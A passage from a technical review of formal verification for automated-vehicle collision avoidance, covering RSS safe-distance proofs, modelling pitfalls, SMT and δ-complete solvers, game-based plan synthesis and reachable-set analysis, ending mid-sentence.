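In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) formalize this argument in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. Their model is a loop. On each pass, the controller compares the gap with the safe distance given by the formula. The lead car may always choose any acceleration within its limits, including maximum braking. The follower may do the same if the gap is safe, but must brake if it is not. The cars then move for up to ρ seconds, and the loop repeats any number of times. Speeds, positions and limits are symbols rather than numbers, so one proof covers every value.

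The proof depends on a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after each pass. With x for position, it is

x_ego + v_ego² / (2b_ego) ≤ x_lead + v_lead² / (2b_lead)

Each side is the position where a car would stop if it braked at its stated rate b. When the car has speed v and acceleration a (negative for braking), its stopping position moves at the rate v(1 + a/b). When the ego vehicle brakes at b_ego or harder, this rate is zero or negative, so its stopping position never moves forward. The lead car cannot brake harder than b_lead, so its stopping position never moves back. Therefore, if the statement is true when the ego vehicle starts to brake, it stays true.

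The rest of the gap allows for the ego vehicle's response time. In the motorway example, the two cars would stop 26.9 m apart if both started braking at the same moment. If the ego vehicle instead accelerates for half a second before braking, its stopping point moves forward by exactly that distance.

Strauss and Mitsch also proved that the formula is optimal, meaning that if the gap is any shorter, some permitted sequence of actions ends in a collision. In that sequence, the ego vehicle accelerates during its response, so a vehicle guaranteed not to accelerate then can follow more closely. They proved safety and optimality for cars driving towards each other in one lane as well. The two cars in the example would need 279 m between them if they were driving towards each other and both braked at 4 m/s². Sideways movement remained an open problem.

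In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) let the response time and the available braking vary within bounds during the drive, and proved safety for trips of any length. They also covered a car approaching from behind, where the worst case is that the other car accelerates fully and the ego vehicle must speed up to escape. To an observer moving at the maximum speed, this looks like the braking problem in reverse, so the same reasoning works. However, each proof involves only one other car. With one ahead and one behind, the ego vehicle might have to brake and accelerate at the same time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give this conflict as a reason not to require a lead car to speed up.

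### When the ego vehicle has the better brakes

If an automated car can brake harder than the car ahead, comparing where the two would stop can give the wrong answer about whether the gap is safe. Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff account for this in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*. They started from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which requires a gap that prevents a collision if the car in front brakes suddenly but does not say how large it must be. They derived the gap in Isabelle, a general-purpose theorem prover, assuming that the automated car reacts instantly.

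The answer depends on where the ego vehicle would come to rest. If that is short of the lead car's present position, no collision is possible. If it is at or beyond the lead car's own resting place, full braking by both cars ends in a collision. Between those two positions, the cars can still collide while both are moving, provided the ego vehicle is faster, brakes harder and would stop sooner. The gap must then exceed

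(v_ego − v_lead)² / (2(b_ego − b_lead))

Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 30 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the lead car travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². The minimum safe gap is 12.5 m, and with a gap of 10 m the cars touch after 1.4 seconds. Subtracting the lead car's stopping distance of 50 m from the ego vehicle's 56.25 m gives a gap of only 6.25 m. A developer who set b_ego above b_lead in the RSS formula to account for the ego vehicle's better brakes could therefore get an unsafe gap. The theorem of Strauss and Mitsch avoids this problem by requiring b_ego to be the smaller of the two values. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous test scenes, instead uses the larger of two lower bounds.

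Rizaldi and colleagues used Isabelle to generate a program from their proof and ran it on 3.9 million records of cars on a US highway. It found a safe distance in 99.74% of them. This is a lenient test, because two cars with the same speed and the same brakes pass it at any gap if the driver behind reacts instantly. When the program allowed for measurement errors, it could confirm fewer cases, down to 90.92% for the largest errors tried. In the full proof text, which has the same title, Rizaldi and Immler (2026) add a reaction time during which the ego vehicle holds its speed. In the motorway example, that assumption reduces the gap from 83.2 m to 71.25 m.

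### Mistakes that formal models exposed

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote their proofs for human readers. In *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018) restated the rules precisely enough for a theorem prover and found several inconsistencies.

The most serious problem is delay. RSS allows time for a car to respond, but it assumes the car receives everyone's position and speed instantly. If the ego vehicle's information is half a second old and its response takes another half second, it may accelerate for a full second before braking, so it needs a gap of 111.4 m instead of 83.2 m. Including the whole delay in the response time ρ fixes this example, but Roohi and colleagues did not know how to repair the rules in general and wanted a formal proof of any repair. They also found that the text of RSS restricts a car's acceleration at an instant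 when the situation is not yet dangerous, although the car cannot predict what will happen next. Read literally, the rules also forbid a rear car from ever moving forward again once it has stopped in response to danger.

They examined nine automatic verification tools and found that none could express the problem. KeYmaera X and Isabelle can handle much of it because a person guides the proof, for example by supplying the loop invariant. But the controller in Strauss and Mitsch's model receives the exact current state, so their theorem does not cover a controller acting on old information.

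Small changes in a controller's logic can introduce errors too. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2022) models a safety controller that checks each acceleration requested by the main driving software and either approves it or brakes fully. The first of five versions assumes that the car will accelerate as hard as it can until the next check. A later version uses the requested acceleration instead, so it intervenes less often, but the obvious formula for it fails when the car stops before the next check.

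Suppose the car is moving at 2 m/s and must stop within 0.3 m. The software requests braking at 4 m/s², full braking is 8 m/s², and the next check is a second away. According to the formula, after that second the car will be back where it started, rolling backwards at 2 m/s, and will need 0.25 m to stop, so the controller approves the request. In reality the car stops after 0.5 m, 0.2 m past the limit. Full braking would have stopped it in time.

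Selvaraj and colleagues corrected the formula by treating early stops separately. They also showed that KeYmaera X accepts the faulty formula if the model includes only complete control cycles. Cars in the model cannot reverse, so a run in which the car stops early never completes its cycle, and the model excludes it. The resulting proof is valid but does not cover the dangerous runs.

A correct model can still differ from the software. Prebet and colleagues found that the "brake" command in a simulator supplied for their case study only lowered the car's target speed by 5 m/s, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would speed up to 15 m/s. They trained a new neural network with direct control over braking and compared it with their proved conditions, but still found 538 crashes in the simulator's default setting.

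In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, Ishii (2026) measured a smaller discrepancy between planned and actual motion. The study tested the part of Autoware, an open-source driving system, that makes a car follow its planned path. In simulation, the car came within about 0.2 to 0.4 m of its target position and 0.8 m/s of its target speed. If a developer calculated the motorway gap from the planned speed but the car was going 0.8 m/s faster, the gap would be almost 7 m too short.

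### A car that cuts in

These safety theorems all assume that the ego vehicle starts with enough room. Strauss and Mitsch make a safe gap a starting condition, and Prebet and colleagues exclude starts from which a crash is unavoidable. Selvaraj and colleagues let the required stopping point change during the drive, but never to a point within the ego vehicle's braking distance, although a car changing lanes can appear there.

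Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s, the full 83.2 m behind the car ahead. A car from the next lane, also at 30 m/s, moves into that space 10 m in front of the ego vehicle. Until then, RSS did not require any particular gap between the two, because it treats a situation as dangerous only if the cars are too close both along and across the road (*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, 2026). Once the newcomer is too close sideways, the ego vehicle needs 83.2 m but has only 10 m. Keeping further back from the original lead car would not have helped, because the newcomer chooses where to enter.

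If the newcomer immediately brakes at 8 m/s², an ego vehicle that holds its speed for half a second and then brakes at 4 m/s² hits it after 1.8 seconds. Braking at 8 m/s² only delays the collision to 2.75 seconds. Even if it can brake as hard as the newcomer, the ego vehicle needs a gap of 15 m, the distance it covers before it starts to brake. If the newcomer instead keeps going at 30 m/s, the ego vehicle can reopen the gap by braking at 4 m/s², but for about 2 seconds full braking by the newcomer would still force a collision.

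By De Gelder and Op den Camp's method, even cut-ins that leave a gap of less than a metre can be foreseeable, so a developer may not be justified in assuming that nobody cuts in so closely. *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (2025) tested assisted cars in live traffic and recorded some cutting in sharply enough to make the driver behind react strongly.

Most close cut-ins end without a crash. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), Autoware completed 108 cut-in tests without a collision, including two that began with the cars overlapping lengthwise. So few tests can't rule out a collision rate of up to about 2.7% at 95% confidence. A worst-case adversary would also choose its braking to suit the gap.

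Early warning helps more than a longer following distance. *Why Anticipatory Sensing Matters in Commercial ACC Systems under Cut-In Scenarios* (2024) estimated collision risks for adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. Without sensing delay, every cut-in in the study was safe. Delay made aggressive cut-ins much more dangerous, particularly when the car cutting in was slower than the car behind it, but anticipating the manoeuvre by 0.6 seconds kept the risk low. These risks are probabilities under a traffic model, so they do not bound what an adversary can do. A car at the limit of its tyres can cross a lane in about a second, which leaves little time for anticipation.

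Under a separate RSS rule against reckless cut-ins, the car that cuts in is at fault, but the gap is still shorter than the safe distance. The ego vehicle might still avoid a collision by steering, but a single-lane formula cannot show whether it has room.

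## How can a satisfiability solver look for a hazardous manoeuvre?

The safe-distance formula was possible because the adversary's best move, braking fully at once, is obvious. In most traffic scenes nobody knows the best move beforehand, so a program has to search for it. One method is to describe the scene as a list of equations and inequalities, add the condition that a collision occurs, and check whether any values satisfy the whole list. Programs that do this are called *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) solvers, where "modulo theories" means that the formula may contain arithmetic as well as "and", "or" and "not". A solver either returns values that satisfy every condition or reports that none exist. *Controller Synthesis with Inductive Proofs for Piecewise Linear Systems* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2015) notes that modern solvers routinely handle linear problems with thousands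 of variables and millions of constraints.

### From a scene to a formula

Two cars travel in one lane at 20 m/s. The lead car is the adversary and can brake at up to 8 m/s². The ego vehicle holds its speed for 1 second after the lead car starts to brake, then brakes at 6 m/s² until it stops. It covers 20 + 20²/12 = 53.3 m, while the lead car can stop in 20²/16 = 25 m, so the lead car can cause a collision if the gap is less than 28.3 m when it starts to brake.

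A solver can find a hazardous manoeuvre without the stopping-distance argument. Time runs in half-second steps from k = 0, when the lead car starts to brake, to k = 9, by which time the ego vehicle has stopped. Each car has a position x[k] and a speed v[k] at every instant, and a constant acceleration a[k] during every step, which makes 58 unknowns for the two cars. Positions are measured at the ego vehicle's front bumper and the lead car's rear bumper, and G is the initial gap between them.

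| Part of the formula | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Start | x_ego[0] = 0, x_lead[0] = G, v_ego[0] = v_lead[0] = 20 |
| Motion of each car | v[k+1] = v[k] + 0.5 a[k] and x[k+1] = x[k] + 0.25 (v[k] + v[k+1]) |
| Lead car's limits | −8 ≤ a_lead[k] ≤ 2, v_lead[k] ≥ 0, a_lead[0] < 0 |
| Ego vehicle's rule | a_ego[0] = a_ego[1] = 0; from k = 2, a_ego[k] = −6 if v_ego[k] ≥ 3, otherwise −2 v_ego[k] |
| Hazard | x_lead[k] ≤ x_ego[k] for at least one k from 1 to 9 |

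The lead car's accelerations are the only free variables, and they determine everything else. A solution therefore describes an attack step by step. This is the fixed-program question, with the ego vehicle's rule as the program.

For G = 25 the formula is satisfiable. One solution has the lead car braking at 8 m/s² until it stops:

| Time (s) | Lead speed (m/s) | Ego speed (m/s) | Gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
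| 0 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| 1 | 12 | 20 | 21 |
| 2 | 4 | 14 | 12 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 11 | 6.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| 3.5 | 0 | 5 | −1.25 |

The negative gap means the cars have already collided, at about 3.3 seconds and 6.3 m/s (23 km/h). A solver stops at the first solution it finds, which may not be the worst. Steady braking at 7.5 m/s² also causes a crash, so the solver might return that instead.

For G = 30 the formula is unsatisfiable, and the contradiction can be followed by hand. No matter how the lead car brakes within its limit, the motion equations put it at 30 + 25 = 55 m or further after 2.5 seconds. Its speed cannot be negative, so it is still at 55 m or further at the end, when the ego vehicle's rule puts the ego vehicle at 53.5 m. A collision at k = 9 would require the lead car to be at 53.5 m or less, which is impossible. Similar contradictions rule out a collision at the other eight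 instants. The hazard line requires a collision at one or more of the nine, so no solution exists.

Trying gaps between 25 and 30 m narrows the threshold to 28.5 m, slightly more than the exact 28.3 m, so the error is on the safe side. It comes from the ego vehicle's last time step. The vehicle reaches 2 m/s after 4 seconds and would stop a third of a second later, but the model spreads the stop over the whole half-second, which adds 0.17 m to the stopping distance.

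A rule that looks simpler would have been dangerous. If the ego vehicle must always brake at exactly 6 m/s², its speed after the last step has to be −1 m/s, but the formula forbids negative speeds. The formula is then unsatisfiable for every gap, even 5 m, because no motion satisfies the rule, with or without a collision. Selvaraj and colleagues found a similar problem in KeYmaera X. One safeguard is to delete the hazard line and check that the remaining formula has a solution.

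A valid "unsatisfiable" result applies only to this model and these 4.5 seconds. It also assumes that the lead car changes its braking only at half-second intervals. That assumption doesn't affect the result here, because the worst attack is constant braking, but an adversary that steers may gain from changing course at other times.

### Steering and approximate answers

The braking formula is easy for a solver because each line only adds unknowns or multiplies them by fixed numbers. Steering is harder because a car with speed v and heading θ moves sideways at v sin θ, which multiplies one unknown by the sine of another. Huang and colleagues point out that functions such as sine can make the problem undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every formula of this kind.

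Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, avoid this by accepting a small numerical tolerance, δ. Their procedure gives one of two answers:

- "Unsatisfiable" means that the exact formula has no solution. If the formula describes an attack, no such attack exists in the model.
- "δ-satisfiable" means that a loosened formula has a solution. Every constraint of the form f ≥ 0 becomes f ≥ −δ, and every equation may be off by up to δ.

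The procedure must return "δ-satisfiable" if a real attack exists and "unsatisfiable" if even the loosened formula has no solution. If only the loosened formula has a solution, either result is correct. A proof of safety is therefore reliable, but a reported attack may be a false alarm. Replaying the reported manoeuvre in an accurate simulation can show whether it ends in a collision.

Even a small tolerance δ can change the solver's answer. With δ = 0.1, each of the nine position updates for each car may be off by 0.1 m. Together these errors can close the gap by 1.8 m, more than the 1.5 m left over when the cars start 30 m apart. The solver could then report the safe 30 m case as "δ-satisfiable". With δ = 0.001, the accumulated error is far below 1.5 m, so the answer must be "unsatisfiable".

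A common technique is for the solver to work with ranges of values instead of single values. For instance, a car with a speed between 19 and 20 m/s and a heading within 0.05 radians (3°) of straight ahead drifts at most 1 m sideways in one second. If a collision requires a drift of 2 m in that time, the solver can discard all of those motions at once. It splits the remaining ranges into smaller ones until it has discarded everything or found a small range that it cannot rule out at the chosen tolerance. The solver dReal works this way, and the tool dReach uses it to analyze vehicles whose programs switch between modes such as "cruise" and "brake".

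*The ksmt calculus is a δ-complete decision procedure for non-linear constraints* (2021) describes another method, which picks a single candidate point and computes f there to within δ/4. If the result is above −δ/2, the true value is above −δ and the method returns "δ-satisfiable". Otherwise, the true value is clearly negative and the candidate fails. Because there is a limit on how fast f can change, nearby points fail too, and the method adds a linear constraint that excludes them all.

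### Collisions between time steps

Checking positions only at fixed instants can miss a collision. Suppose two cars, each 5 m long and 2 m wide, cross at right angles at 20 m/s. If their centres reach the crossing point together, the cars overlap for 0.35 seconds. Samples 0.2 seconds before that moment and 0.3 seconds after it show no contact, so a formula with half-second steps can be unsatisfiable even though the cars collide. Steps of 0.2 seconds would detect this collision but could miss a glancing one, such as when one car arrives 0.25 seconds after the other and they overlap for only 0.1 seconds.

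A published example contains the same kind of error. *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Ghosh, Sadigh and colleagues, 2016) describes a tool that looks for a plan that meets a list of requirements and, if none exists, suggests the smallest change that would allow one. In one test, two cars start at rest 1 m from a crossing point. The other car accelerates at 2 m/s², and the ego vehicle must accelerate at between 1.5 and 2.5 m/s². The cars must never both be within 0.5 m of the crossing point at the same time. No plan achieves this, so the tool proposes a smaller forbidden zone, which starts 0.24 m before the crossing point for the ego vehicle and ends 0.43 m beyond it for the other car.

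The tool checks the cars every 0.2 seconds. If the ego vehicle accelerates at 1.5 m/s², it is 0.25 m short of the crossing point after 1 second, just outside the reduced zone. At 1.2 seconds the other car is 0.44 m past the crossing point, also just outside. Between these checks, from 1.01 to 1.20 seconds, both cars are inside the zone, and no permitted acceleration prevents this. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the cars will not collide. The tool's alternative, letting the ego vehicle accelerate at as little as 0.68 m/s², comes much closer to working, because both cars are then in the original zone for only about a hundredth of a second. Lowering the limit to 0.66 m/s² would keep them apart.

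One way to catch collisions between samples is to enlarge the hazard. With half-second steps, every moment is within a quarter of a second of a sample, and a car at 20 m/s moves 5 m in that time. In the crossing example, the cars touch only if their centres are less than 3.5 m apart both along and across the road. If the formula instead counts any sample with both distances below 8.5 m as a hazard, "unsatisfiable" rules out collisions at every moment, as long as neither car exceeds 20 m/s. The larger hazard also causes more false alarms. Steps of 0.1 seconds need only 1 m of enlargement, but they make the formula five times as long. O'Kelly, Abbas and colleagues (2016) warn in *APEX* that too fine a division makes automated analysis intractable.

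Another remedy is to put the differential equations of motion into the formula, so that the solver checks the whole path rather than samples from it. *Satisfiability Modulo ODEs* (2013) shows that procedures with the δ guarantee exist for such formulas if every variable has a bounded range. Each step in dReach is therefore a change of mode in the vehicle's program, with continuous motion between steps.

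### From equations to driving software

In an automated vehicle, one part of the software chooses a manoeuvre, another computes a path and a third controls steering and acceleration. APEX analyzes the first two together, following each decision through to the vehicle's motion. It is meant to let engineers examine aggressive evasive manoeuvres without replacing the controllers with simplified versions.

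A later toolchain, AVCAD, adds a language for describing scenes and combines dReach with S-TaLiRo, the falsification tool that Chen and colleagues used. *Computer-Aided Design for Safe Autonomous Vehicles* (O'Kelly, Abbas and Mangharam, 2017) tests it on a T-junction, where the ego vehicle stops and then turns right into a road with another vehicle on it. The other vehicle may change its acceleration at any moment, within limits.

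The first collision revealed a problem with the model rather than the software, because the other vehicle sped up behind the ego vehicle and ran into it. O'Kelly and colleagues considered this unreasonable behaviour for which the driver behind is always liable, and changed the scenario to end when it happens. The results that follow therefore don't cover such rear-end collisions and can't by themselves support a claim that no collision can occur.

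The next collision exposed a real fault in the design, which let the ego vehicle pull out in front of an accelerating vehicle. With δ = 0.1, dReach took 84 seconds to report the design as δ-unsafe. The developers changed the rule for leaving the stop line so that it considers the other vehicle's speed as well as the gap, and dReach then proved the scenario safe in 42 seconds. Allowing the other vehicle to start anywhere between 9 and 11 m, instead of at exactly 10 m, and adding uncertainty about its motion raised the time to 542 seconds, but the scenario was still safe.

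A motorway on-ramp was much harder. The ego vehicle's cruise controller kept switching between holding its speed and holding its distance, so the vehicle tracked the curved ramp badly. S-TaLiRo found the problem within 8 seconds, while dReach took more than five hours. Longer ramps appeared safe in S-TaLiRo's runs, and dReach proved this in about three minutes for the part of the scenario the runs had identified. Simulations that need little computation can thus show where a more demanding proof is worth attempting.

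dReach cannot represent the optimization problem that the original path planner solves, so AVCAD replaces the planner with a neural network trained on its outputs. Any proof therefore applies to a vehicle that uses the network. To extend the proof to the original planner, a developer would also have to bound the difference between the two.

### Extending a proof beyond its horizon

The 4.5-second horizon was enough for the braking example because the ego vehicle stops and stays stopped. For continuous driving, an unsatisfiable nine-step formula does not rule out a hazard at the tenth step. Adding steps makes the formula larger and still leaves later steps unchecked.

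An invariant, like the one in Strauss and Mitsch's car-following proof, removes the limit. Huang and colleagues express it as a set of states, Inv, that meets three conditions:

1. Every starting state is in Inv.
2. From any state in Inv, one step leads to another state in Inv.
3. Inv contains no hazardous state.

If all three hold, the vehicle can never leave Inv and so never reaches the hazard, however long it drives. Their systems have no adversary. When there is one, the second condition must hold for every action the adversary is allowed. A solver can check this by looking for a state in Inv and a permitted action that together lead outside Inv. A result of "unsatisfiable" proves that the condition holds for all time, even though the formula covers only one step. Strauss and Mitsch's invariant contains squares of speeds, so checking it this way needs a nonlinear solver.

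The invariant set is hard to find. Huang and colleagues divide the possible states into cells, then use the solver to search for the invariant and the controller together. They solve two versions of the problem. The strict version rounds the set of possible next states up to whole cells, so any controller that solves it is safe. The lenient version rounds down, so if it has no solution, no controller of the chosen form can be proved correct by these rules. If neither version settles the question, they use smaller cells. The process ends as long as slight changes to the vehicle's equations would not change the answer.

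### When the ego vehicle may choose its response

So far the ego vehicle has followed a fixed rule. Asking whether any safe response exists is harder, because the formula then contains both "there exists" and "for all". Vazquez-Chanlatte, Ghosh and colleagues (2017), in *Tunable Reactive Synthesis for Lipschitz-Bounded Systems with Temporal Logic Specifications*, call a plan *dominant* if it succeeds whatever the other side does. With u for the ego vehicle's actions and d for the adversary's, the two possibilities are:

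∃ u ∀ d: no hazard (the ego vehicle has a dominant plan)

∃ d ∀ u: hazard (the adversary has a dominant plan)

The second line is the committed-adversary question. Both can be false at once.

Because a solver cannot test a plan against infinitely many adversary sequences one by one, *counterexample-guided synthesis* builds a short list of them. It proposes a plan, searches for an adversary sequence that defeats it, adds that sequence to the list, and then looks for a plan that defeats every sequence on the list. The search ends when no sequence defeats the current plan, which is then dominant, or when no plan defeats the whole list, which means no dominant plan exists.

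The crash barrier scene illustrates the loop. The adversary starts level with the ego vehicle and can reach its side after 2 seconds. By then, a car with constant acceleration a is 2a metres from where it would have been at constant speed. The cars avoid a collision only if they are at least 5 m apart along the road, so their accelerations must differ by at least 2.5 m/s².

| Round | Ego plan | Counterexample | Accelerations it defeats |
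|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brake at 6 m/s² | Swerve and brake at 6 | −6 to −3.5 |
| 2 | Accelerate at 2 m/s² | Swerve and accelerate at 2 | −0.5 to 2 |
| 3 | Brake at 2 m/s² | Swerve and brake at 2 | −4.5 to 0.5 |

The three ranges cover everything from −6 to 2 m/s², so the loop ends without a dominant plan. Plans that vary the braking also fail, because only the position after 2 seconds matters. But no single committed sequence, including the three counterexamples, defeats every plan. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues note that, in general, the last counterexample need not be dominant when the loop runs out of plans.

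Dropping old counterexamples to save effort can trap the loop in a cycle. If it keeps only the latest one, the ego vehicle brakes, the adversary brakes with it, the ego vehicle accelerates, the adversary accelerates with it, and the sequence repeats. *Generating Dominant Strategies for Continuous Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* reports such oscillations even in very simple examples.

With steering, the loop must also handle nonlinear arithmetic. Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao (2018) combine the loop with range-splitting and numerical optimization in *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* to give the δ guarantee for these formulas. Only "unsatisfiable" is exact, and here it proves that the ego vehicle has no dominant plan. A "δ-satisfiable" answer returns a plan that may miss its requirement by up to δ, so a developer who wants a safe plan should demand a clearance larger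 than δ.

### Changing the claim to fit the proof

Ghosh and colleagues use the loop both to find plans and to correct specifications. They write requirements in *signal temporal logic*, which adds "always" and "eventually" to inequalities about quantities such as speed, and lets them measure the margin by which a plan satisfies each requirement. They use *mixed-integer linear programming* (MILP) instead of an SMT solver. MILP finds the best solution to a set of linear constraints in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Unknowns restricted to 0 or 1 represent logical choices.

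Their adversarial example is a race from a standing start. The ego vehicle can accelerate at up to 1 m/s², its rival at up to 2 m/s², and the ego vehicle must be going faster than 0.5 m/s whenever the rival is. The loop soon finds that no plan meets this requirement if the rival accelerates at 2 m/s² throughout. The tool can then weaken the requirement or narrow the assumption about the rival. It narrows the assumption by lowering the rival's acceleration limit to just below the counterexample and running the loop again, and ends with a limit of about 1.2 m/s² (the paper gives both 1.24 and 1.22).

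This limit depends on the 0.2-second time step. At full acceleration the ego vehicle reaches 0.4 m/s after two steps and 0.6 m/s after three, so the limit only has to keep the rival from exceeding 0.5 m/s by the second step. Any acceleration below 1.25 m/s² meets that condition. In continuous time, the correct limit is 1 m/s². A rival accelerating at 1.2 m/s², for example, passes 0.5 m/s after 0.42 seconds and the ego vehicle only after 0.5 seconds, so the requirement fails in between.

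Even a correct limit, such as the bounds Chen and colleagues learned, only states what the claim assumes about other drivers. If the loop reaches its maximum number of rounds before finding an answer, the result is "unknown", which doesn't establish whether a hazardous manoeuvre exists.

Ghosh and colleagues also tried two city manoeuvres. The planner could predict the other cars' behaviour, so these were not tests against an adversary. In a lane change, the planner ran out of safe options after 1.2 seconds. The tool traced the conflict to 39 constraints and proposed raising the ego vehicle's acceleration limit from 1 to 3.5 and its speed limit from 1 to 1.54, in the model's units. In an unprotected left turn, the ego vehicle waited in the junction for oncoming cars until the light turned red. The tool proposed raising the acceleration limit almost twelvefold, to 11.9. This change makes the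 formula solvable, but a developer would do better to stop the vehicle from entering the junction when it may be unable to leave.

An SMT solver may be faster or slower than a MILP solver, depending on the problem. In *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Smith and Leahy (2026) compared the two approaches on 720 randomly generated tasks in which robots with different sensors had to visit places on a map at set times. They used Z3 as the SMT solver, and the open-source SCIP and the commercial Gurobi as the MILP solvers.

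| Solver | Solved | Of these, proved impossible | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 (SMT) | 679 | 541 | 41 |
| Gurobi (MILP) | 695 | 541 | 25 |
| SCIP (MILP) | 471 | 369 | 249 |

Z3 was 50% to 96% faster than SCIP but slower than Gurobi overall. It did best with few robots and long horizons. When Smith and Leahy blocked part of a planned route, Z3 usually found a new plan in less than half the time it took to find the first. Driving also involves long horizons and frequent replanning, so the result is encouraging. But the robots moved between points on a graph with fixed travel times, and nobody was trying to obstruct them. The comparison therefore does not test nonlinear motion or the need for a plan that works against every opponent, which are the two things that make the adversarial problem hard.

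### Plans that react

A dominant plan fixes all of the ego vehicle's actions in advance, which is more than safety requires. A real vehicle can watch the adversary and respond. Over a horizon of H steps, the question becomes:

∃ u₀ ∀ d₀ ∃ u₁ ∀ d₁ … ∃ u_{H−1} ∀ d_{H−1}: no hazard

The ego vehicle picks its first action, the adversary responds, the ego vehicle picks its second action knowing that response, and so on. Each change from "there exists" to "for all" makes the formula harder to solve.

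Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues approach the problem through easier questions. If the ego vehicle has no dominant plan, they ask whether there is a first action after which it could win if the adversary then revealed its entire future sequence. A real vehicle gets no such preview, but they can discard any first action that loses even with one. For the remaining actions, they take the preview away one step at a time until the ego vehicle's choices depend only on what has already happened. The result is a decision tree that gives the ego vehicle a response to each of the adversary's possible moves. For a horizon of H steps, the method needs to consider at most 2H versions of the question.

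To make each search finish, the method rules out blocks of plans instead of single plans, as the barrier table did. If a plan fails by some margin, and small changes to the plan change that margin only slightly, then all sufficiently similar plans fail too. These blocks would shrink to nothing near the boundary between failure and success, so the method enlarges each one a little. It may therefore miss a plan that succeeds by less than a chosen margin, ε, but such a plan would be a poor choice for a real vehicle.

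The paper's abstract mentions an application to autonomous cars, but the worked examples are all versions of rock-paper-scissors, the longest with two rounds. The bound on the number of solver calls suggests why longer games are difficult. If the blocks are 0.5 m/s² wide and accelerations range from −6 to 2 m/s², there are 16 blocks per step. Over the nine steps of the braking example, that gives 16⁹, or about 69 billion, combinations in the worst case, not counting steering.

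## How do reachable sets show that no manoeuvre leads to a collision?

The search for reacting plans ran into billions of combinations because the solver treated each sequence of actions separately. A verifier can avoid this by asking only where the adversary could be at each moment, no matter how it got there. The answer is the adversary's *reachable set*, which contains every state it can get into, from given starting states, under every allowed action:

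R(t) = { x(t) : x(0) ∈ X₀ and d(τ) ∈ D for all τ ≤ t }

D is the set of actions within the manoeuvrability bounds. X₀ is a set of starting states rather than a single state because sensors measure positions and speeds with some error. R(t) is a *forward* reachable set because the calculation starts from the present, whereas a backward one starts from the hazard.

The verifier turns R(t) into the area that the adversary's body could cover at time t. It accepts a plan only if the plan keeps the ego vehicle out of that area at every moment up to the horizon. An accepted plan is therefore dominant, because the area already includes every place the adversary could reach by reacting to it. The verifier computes a separate area for each road user, so checking ten cars takes about ten times as much work as checking one, even though the number of joint action sequences grows exponentially with the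 number of cars.

Suppose an adversary travels at 20 m/s and can accelerate at up to 8 m/s² in any direction. At constant velocity it would be 40 m further on after 2 seconds. Acceleration can shift it by up to ½ × 8 × 2² = 16 m from that point, so it could be anywhere from 24 to 56 m ahead and up to 16 m to either side. To avoid missing a collision between two instants, the verifier computes one region for each time interval:

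| Time interval (s) | Distance ahead (m) | Distance to either side (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 11 | up to 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 9 to 24 | up to 4 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 16 to 39 | up to 9 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 21 to 56 | up to 16 |

Suppose this car approaches the ego vehicle on a two-lane road. Both drive at 20 m/s, they start 80 m apart, and the lane centres are 3.75 m apart. If both hold their speed, they pass each other after 2 seconds. By then the adversary's region covers the ego vehicle's lane, so the verifier rejects the plan. It also rejects braking at 8 m/s², because the ego vehicle would stop after 2.5 seconds, 55 m from where the adversary started, and by then the region extends between 25 and 75 m from that point. Nearly every other plan fails too. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning* (Koschi, 2021) likewise concludes that a vehicle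 that allows for everything physically possible could not safely pass an oncoming car on a two-lane road.

### Sets that a computer can handle

The circle in this example has a simple formula, but most sets of positions and speeds do not. Software therefore advances the set in short steps. If S_k contains the possible positions and speeds at step k, the next set is

S_{k+1} = A S_k ⊕ W

Here A moves every state forward at constant velocity, and W contains every change that acceleration could cause during the step. The symbol ⊕ denotes the *Minkowski sum*, which adds each element of W to each element of A S_k.

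The calculation is fast only if the shapes stay simple after each step. Common choices are convex polytopes, which have flat sides and no dents, and zonotopes, which are symmetric polytopes made by adding line segments. The chosen shape must contain the whole true set. If a square replaces the 16 m circle, for example, the adversary could reach the corners only by accelerating at 11.3 m/s², so a plan that passes through a corner causes a false alarm.

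In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff use over-approximation to meet deadlines. Their method first checks a plan against coarse reachable sets, which are quick to compute, and refines them if time remains.

Rounding can make a reachable set too small. If a computer stores 16 m as slightly less, the set leaves out a thin strip of road that a vehicle could reach. In *Formal specification, monitoring, and verification of autonomous vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi (2019) used the theorem prover Isabelle to prove the correctness of a program that predicts the areas other vehicles could occupy. The proof covers the program's numerical calculations.

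### Legal safety

A usable verifier needs tighter limits on the adversary. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, had already checked plans during test drives at Carnegie Mellon University. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, a paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, compute everything that other road users could physically do and then remove what traffic rules forbid. They assume that other vehicles:

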